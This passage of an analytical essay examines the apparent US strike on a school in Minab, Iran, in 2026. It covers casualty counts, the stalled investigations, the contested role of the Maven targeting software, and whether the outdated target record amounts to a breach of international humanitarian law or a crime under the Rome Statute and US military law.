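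By then the Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the department hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after an action plan of August 2022, then eliminated their posts under Hegseth. It cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Bloomberg's sources put the cut at about 90%, according to *Удар США по школе в Иране* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary for the Ukrainian site Focus. They also said that Central Command's civilian-harm team was by then a single person, who did not check the Minab site before the strike. The original team of ten might have insisted that somebody compare the target list with a public map, even though it could not have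 studied each of the hundreds of buildings listed.

### The strike and the dead

The school began to close when news of the war arrived that morning. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the explosion. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, collected accounts of the attack. A teacher who survived put the first missile at about 11:16, and the Iranian news outlet Etemad Online put it at 11:20. Orenstein's article gives an earlier time, between 10:00 and 10:45.

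Accounts also differ on the number of missiles and the time between them. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two missiles, while Iran's education ministry and Orenstein counted three. A teacher who survived said the second hit less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor described a longer sequence, in which staff moved pupils into a prayer room and the principal telephoned parents before the next missile struck that room. The interval matters because forces must cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Nobody could have seen the first explosion, recognised a school and stopped the next missile in under a minute, but if ten minutes passed between strikes, investigators would have to ask who was watching.

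The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. TIME (2026) reports that experts found parts consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile among the remnants that Iranian state media displayed, although the magazine could not verify where the fragments came from. The United States is the only party to the war known to operate Tomahawks. Video also shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door the same day.

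The death toll varies by source, partly because early counts relied on remains that doctors had not yet identified. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* repeats Iranian state media's figure, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
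|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as AP reports it | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reports it | 182 | 168 |
| Crootof, April | At least 175 | Most (she writes "mainly schoolgirls") |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The lower figures are the most reliable. Airwars identified all 157 victims in its count by name. The prosecutor, an Iranian official with no obvious reason to understate the toll, reduced it from 168 after detailed investigations. The prosecutor's count consists of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Cohen's version may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children.

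### The investigations

According to Cohen's sources, US military analysts had finished the first two stages of a "battle damage assessment" within a week, and the results indicated US responsibility. These stages cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its intended target. An unnamed official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site. In public, President Trump first blamed Iran and then suggested that Iran might own Tomahawks.

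The military raised its preliminary inquiry to a "15-6" investigation, which can lead to disciplinary action, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*. A general from outside Central Command ran it and, lawmakers say, submitted a first version in April. Central Command has held the report since then. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "complex" and unfinished, and that the building stood on an active cruise-missile base. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on a Duke University blog, defends him and objects that critics allege war crimes without the key facts.

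By early July, the military had still not begun the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources call the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and suspect that leaders feared an embarrassing result. A US official told him that the independent investigation was supposed to replace this stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Central Command restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

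Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October to ask for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) also covers this plan. The elections have passed, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has released anything.

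The UN mission, a group of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September. Its conclusions are not binding. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and so was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an attack on the base. The White House dismissed the findings, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility. The US government has acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base.

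### People, institutions or software

In the first weeks, many people blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026, Semafor) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts instead. In their account, the base was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance from a list compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images, but the sources did not know whether anyone had asked. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

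Crootof blames the Pentagon, which in her view already knew how to use AI responsibly and reduce misidentification but abandoned the practices for doing so. She accepts that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI can spread such errors faster, but she thinks arguing over the software distracts from a flawed process for selecting targets.

Software plays a larger role in Bloomberg's account, which was published in September and based on people who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, the Maven Smart System then recommended it for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. According to Kalinin's summary, Maven draws on more than 150 sources, and some staff expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence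 by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike.

These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and the software appears to have passed it on. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff were also less careful because they thought the software was checking something it was not. Orenstein had already written that AI may have "laundered" the old error into the strike package with false analytical confidence. Opinio Juris similarly describes AI as amplifying existing failures without necessarily creating the faulty intelligence. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI model misread an image of the school or invented the target.

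Satellite images, public web pages, video and lists of the dead independently establish that the building had been a school for about a decade, that it looked like one, and roughly how many people died there. Much of the rest still depends on unnamed officials, including the accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings, Maven's recommendation and the staff's excessive trust. Several outlets have reported parts of what these officials described, but they may have spoken to the same few people or repeated one another, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a human made the final decision, but he was giving his own assessment, not reporting the investigators' findings.

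Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Supporters who say it did should have to show the figures. But a rise in civilian deaths could also come from more strikes, looser rules or fewer civilian-harm staff, so it does not show that Maven made any particular strike less accurate.

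### Applying the duty to verify

On the reported facts, the DIA record was the doubtful item. It might have been right, since many old barracks are still used as barracks, but nobody had good grounds for relying on it without checking the site again. Maven's recommendation could not supply those grounds. If the software ranked the site based on the record's IRGC label, its output repeated the record and added no evidence about the building. A commander who saw both the DIA record and Maven's recommendation had only one source, like the reviewers before the Belgrade bombing who compared two copies of the same wrong location.

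The analyst in 2019 knew that the site had changed. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew that data on Iranian targets were old. The staff who used Maven may have known neither fact. No public evidence shows that anyone in the approval chain knew that children were in the building.

The necessary check was feasible by almost any standard. The building had stood in the same place for years, satellites could photograph it, and the United States and its ally chose the day the war began. Nearly 900 strikes were reported in the first 12 hours. If comparing an old image with a new one takes half an hour, 45 analysts could check one building per strike in one ten-hour day, or five per strike in five days. A force preparing a campaign of this size can find that time, and software could have shortened the work. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison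 with public services such as Google Maps, which would pass anomalies to a human.

A commander who saw the age warnings should therefore have had staff recheck the old records, starting with buildings in towns. If some buildings remained unchecked when the war began, the commander should have left them out of the opening strikes and attacked the parts of the base that staff had verified. The base reportedly held cruise missiles, which Iran could have fired or moved. That is the best argument against waiting, and a reason to hit launchers and missile stores quickly, but it does not justify hitting a separately fenced building when the only evidence about it was a label from years earlier.

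Some facts could change this assessment. If reviewers looked at a recent image the day before the strike and honestly misread it, they checked poorly rather than not at all, which is easier to excuse. The senior commanders would be harder to blame if the warnings that were bypassed concerned other targets, but the people who approved the site on an old record would not.

### Leaving out what only hindsight reveals

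The information available to a reasonable commander at the time includes whatever a feasible check would have produced. Otherwise, a commander could avoid responsibility by not looking. The available information therefore includes the 2025 satellite image that nobody opened, but not a photograph of schoolbags in the rubble. The number of dead does not affect whether the commander was careless, because one who skipped the same check and happened to hit a real barracks would have been just as careless.

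A mistake looks obvious once everyone knows about it. A journalist who already has the school's name can find its website in seconds, but an analyst with coordinates and 200 other files first has to notice a painted playground. The building also stood inside the old boundary of a real base, where a sports field would not be surprising.

Investigators can test how visible the mistake was. They could mix the Minab file, as it stood on 27 February, with 49 other files and give them all to 40 analysts who have never heard of the case. The analysts would have the same tools and time per file as Central Command's staff had. If 35 of them spot the school, the original reviewers probably did not look properly. If only three do, the reviewers were not unusually careless, and the fault lies with whoever gave them so little time or such poor tools. Repeating the test with public maps on the screen would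 show how much the maps would have helped.

### Honest mistakes and the responsibility of the state

The commanders may sincerely have believed that the building was naval, and no public evidence suggests otherwise. But an honest mistake can still be unreasonable, and whether their belief was reasonable depends on what they did to check it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaches the principle of distinction. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that the attack appears to have breached Articles 51(2) and 52(1) of AP I, which forbid making civilians and civilian objects the object of attack. He assumes that nobody was using the school for military purposes, and considers both rules binding on the United States as customary law. Orenstein also starts from an objective rule, under which the target must actually be military, but explains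 that the United States requires only a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. The American reading seems fairer to commanders, who can act only on what they can find out. If the checks before the Minab strike fell short, both readings lead to the same result, because an unreasonable belief fails the American test too.

Orenstein points out that the failure to verify is also a breach in its own right. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* similarly describes the strike as a direct attack based on outdated intelligence, after an apparent failure to verify the target.

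It is possible to establish that the United States breached this duty without finding a guilty individual, and it is no excuse that the analyst who knew about the changes never met the officer who chose the coordinates. The 2019 note matters most here because it shows that the government held information that a working system would have passed on, though it does not prove that any commander knew about the school.

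Crootof worries that the law leaves a gap when an accident involves no wrongful act, because the state then owes nothing under the rules on state responsibility and no individual is guilty of a crime. This is right for a true accident, such as a missile whose guidance fails despite proper maintenance. The gap matters less for Minab, because failing to take feasible precautions is a wrongful act even if nobody intended harm. A state that breaches IHL owes reparation, but in practice the families in Minab have no obvious court where they can claim it, and the United States has not accepted responsibility. Crootof proposes a mechanism that would compensate civilians for wartime accidents whether or not anyone is to blame. It would also give armed forces a financial reason to keep their target records current.

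### When a mistake becomes a crime

Individual guilt requires more than a breach by the state. The main legal routes to it differ in who can be liable and what that person must have known.

| Legal route | Who can be liable | What the person must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty to verify | The state | Nothing; the question is whether its forces did everything feasible |
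| Attack on a civilian object, Article 8(2)(b)(ii) of the Rome Statute | Anyone who directs the attack | Meant to attack the object and knew that it was civilian |
| Command responsibility, Article 28(a) | A military commander, or someone effectively acting as one | Knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes |
| Command responsibility, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as most civilian officials | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |
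| Dereliction of duty, Article 92(3) of the US military code | Members of the US armed forces | Knew or should have known of the duty, and neglected it or wilfully failed to perform it |

A trial at the International Criminal Court is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the court would need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, which the United States could veto. The statute still influences how lawyers think about war crimes.

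Article 30 of the statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists, here that the building is civilian. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it left the accused without the required state of mind. The mistake need not be reasonable. An officer who carelessly but sincerely took the school for a naval building would therefore not be guilty of intentionally attacking a civilian object, even though the state had broken the law. Orenstein is right that an error from a stale database falls well short of the crime.

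The UN mission used a lower standard. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessness, and its description of the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason, whereas a negligent person may never notice the risk. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, likewise argues that recklessness may be criminal. Under AP I, certain attacks on civilians are grave breaches if committed "wilfully", and the judges in the Galić case held that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. Orenstein leaves out this line of cases and treats AP I and the Rome Statute as setting the same high standard.

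The mission's choice of crime is more open to question. According to Anzalone and AP, it named launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes it as naming "making a civilian object the object of an attack", so the mission may have used both. A typical indiscriminate attack is shelling a whole town because there are soldiers somewhere in it. A precision missile that hits the building on the target sheet does not easily fit that description. Additional Protocol I also makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The finding therefore depends on a broader customary crime, and a court might not accept it. Attacking a civilian object fits the facts better, if recklessness is enough for that crime.

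### Whether a warning about old data is knowledge about one building

If the reports about the bypassed warnings are true, they are the best evidence of recklessness. How strong that evidence is depends on what information the warnings gave the commanders.

A general notice that target data for Iran are out of date gives a commander almost no information about a particular building. An alert on the school's own record, for example that nobody had reviewed it for ten years, would give a commander a specific reason to check that site, but most old records are probably still right. Only a note that the site had changed, like the one from 2019, would suggest that this building no longer matched its label. Even a commander who read that note might not have known that the building was a school. On the public evidence, the commanders saw a warning that the data were old but never saw the note.

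Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 targets depend on very old records, and that each target has an independent 1% chance of now being a school, a clinic or a block of flats. The commander can honestly believe that any one building is military, and will usually be right. But if the commander approves all 300 without a new check, there is about a 95% chance that at least one strike will hit such a place.

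A prosecutor might argue that a commander who approves the whole list has the knowledge the law requires. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and this commander can be almost sure that some strike will kill civilians by mistake. But the argument would also condemn careful forces. If thorough checks reduced the error rate to one in a thousand, a campaign against 3,000 targets would carry the same 95% chance of at least one such mistake, and the law does not treat every long war as a crime. The difference between the two commanders is that the first could have removed most of the danger with a half-hour check of each building. Failing to do so is evidence of recklessness or neglect, but not of knowledge about the school in Minab.

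A much weaker warning is enough to trigger the duty to verify. Even the general notice raises slight doubt, which requires another check when there is time for one. A state can therefore breach the duty by ignoring a warning that is too vague to convict anyone of intentionally attacking a school.

### What commanders answer for

Orenstein doubts that command responsibility applies, partly because he reads Article 28 as reaching only commanders who knew about a violation or deliberately ignored clear signs of one. That is the test for civilian superiors in Article 28(b). Article 28(a) holds a military commander responsible if the commander "should have known", which is easier to prove. The Article 28(b) test would apply to most civilian officials, although a defence secretary who gives operational orders might count as effectively acting as a military commander.

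His conclusion may still be right for another reason. Under both parts of Article 28, a superior is responsible for crimes that subordinates commit. If the officers who chose the coordinates honestly took the school for a naval building, they did not commit the crime of intentionally attacking it, so there is no crime for which the superior could be responsible. "Should have known" refers to the subordinates' crimes, not to the use of the building. Command responsibility would become relevant if a subordinate knew about the school, or if a court held that recklessness was enough for the underlying crime.

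Orenstein also wrote before the reports of bypassed warnings. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) had already quoted his article in March. His view held only if there was no evidence that commanders had received a specific warning of the misclassification. CNN's later reporting does not quite provide that evidence, since a warning that information is old is not a warning that a target is misclassified, but it weakens his account of a systemic failure in which nobody in particular had been alerted.

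He thinks that dereliction of duty under US military law is the most realistic charge, and the later reports strengthen that argument. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone had a duty to re-check old records, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. They would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. US targeting doctrine, as Orenstein describes it, requires current data and a review of all sources, and does not let officers accept a database label without checking it. A commander who dismissed a warning that the data was old in order to save time would fit the offence well.

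Such a case could still fail if the rules allowed senior commanders to override an alert, because a commander who did so may have used poor judgement without neglecting a duty. The offence also covers only people subject to military law, which excludes Hegseth and civilian analysts at the DIA. The blame could also fall on the wrong person, because the officer who typed the coordinates is easy to identify, while the decision to leave two systems unconnected for years may not have been any one person's.

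Earlier cases suggest that serious punishment is unlikely. After a US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed at least 42 people in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, the military punished nobody.

### The duty to investigate

Customary law requires states to investigate war crimes that their forces may have committed and to prosecute suspects where appropriate (ICRC Rule 158). According to Orenstein, US military instructions go further and require commanders to report and investigate any incident that may have violated the law of war. A credible allegation is enough to trigger this duty. Within about a week of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war-crimes investigation, and the Pentagon's own inquiry shows that it accepted the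 need for some investigation.

Rule 158 does not require a state to publish its investigation report, so Orenstein goes too far when he writes that a thorough, independent and publicly disclosed investigation "is the law". Some of the intelligence behind a strike may also be properly secret. But outsiders can tell whether the inquiry was genuine only if the state publishes its report, and two dozen senators have asked for an unclassified version. In that version, the state could leave out how satellites work and still tell the families when somebody last reviewed the record.

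Besides conducting interviews, investigators of a strike that involved an AI-DSS should preserve the database record as it stood on the morning of the strike, the software's version, recommendation and ranking, every alert shown on screen, the name of anyone who dismissed one, and a record of how long the reviewer had the file open. These logs could settle much of the disagreement between Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's. If the site was already on the approved list before Maven ranked it, people made the main mistake, but if planners added it because Maven recommended it, their trust in the software contributed much more to the error.

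An investigation also matters for targets that forces have not yet attacked. Within about a week of the strike, the US military had evidence that outdated records had contributed to the destruction of a school, and other targets came from the same databases. From then on, a commander could no longer treat an old label as an ordinary working assumption. The Yeshiva World reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures, which suggests that the command reached much the same conclusion. If forces strike another school because of an old record, the officers who approved the strike will find it very hard to call the mistake reasonable, and so will any superior who kept the Minab findings from them.
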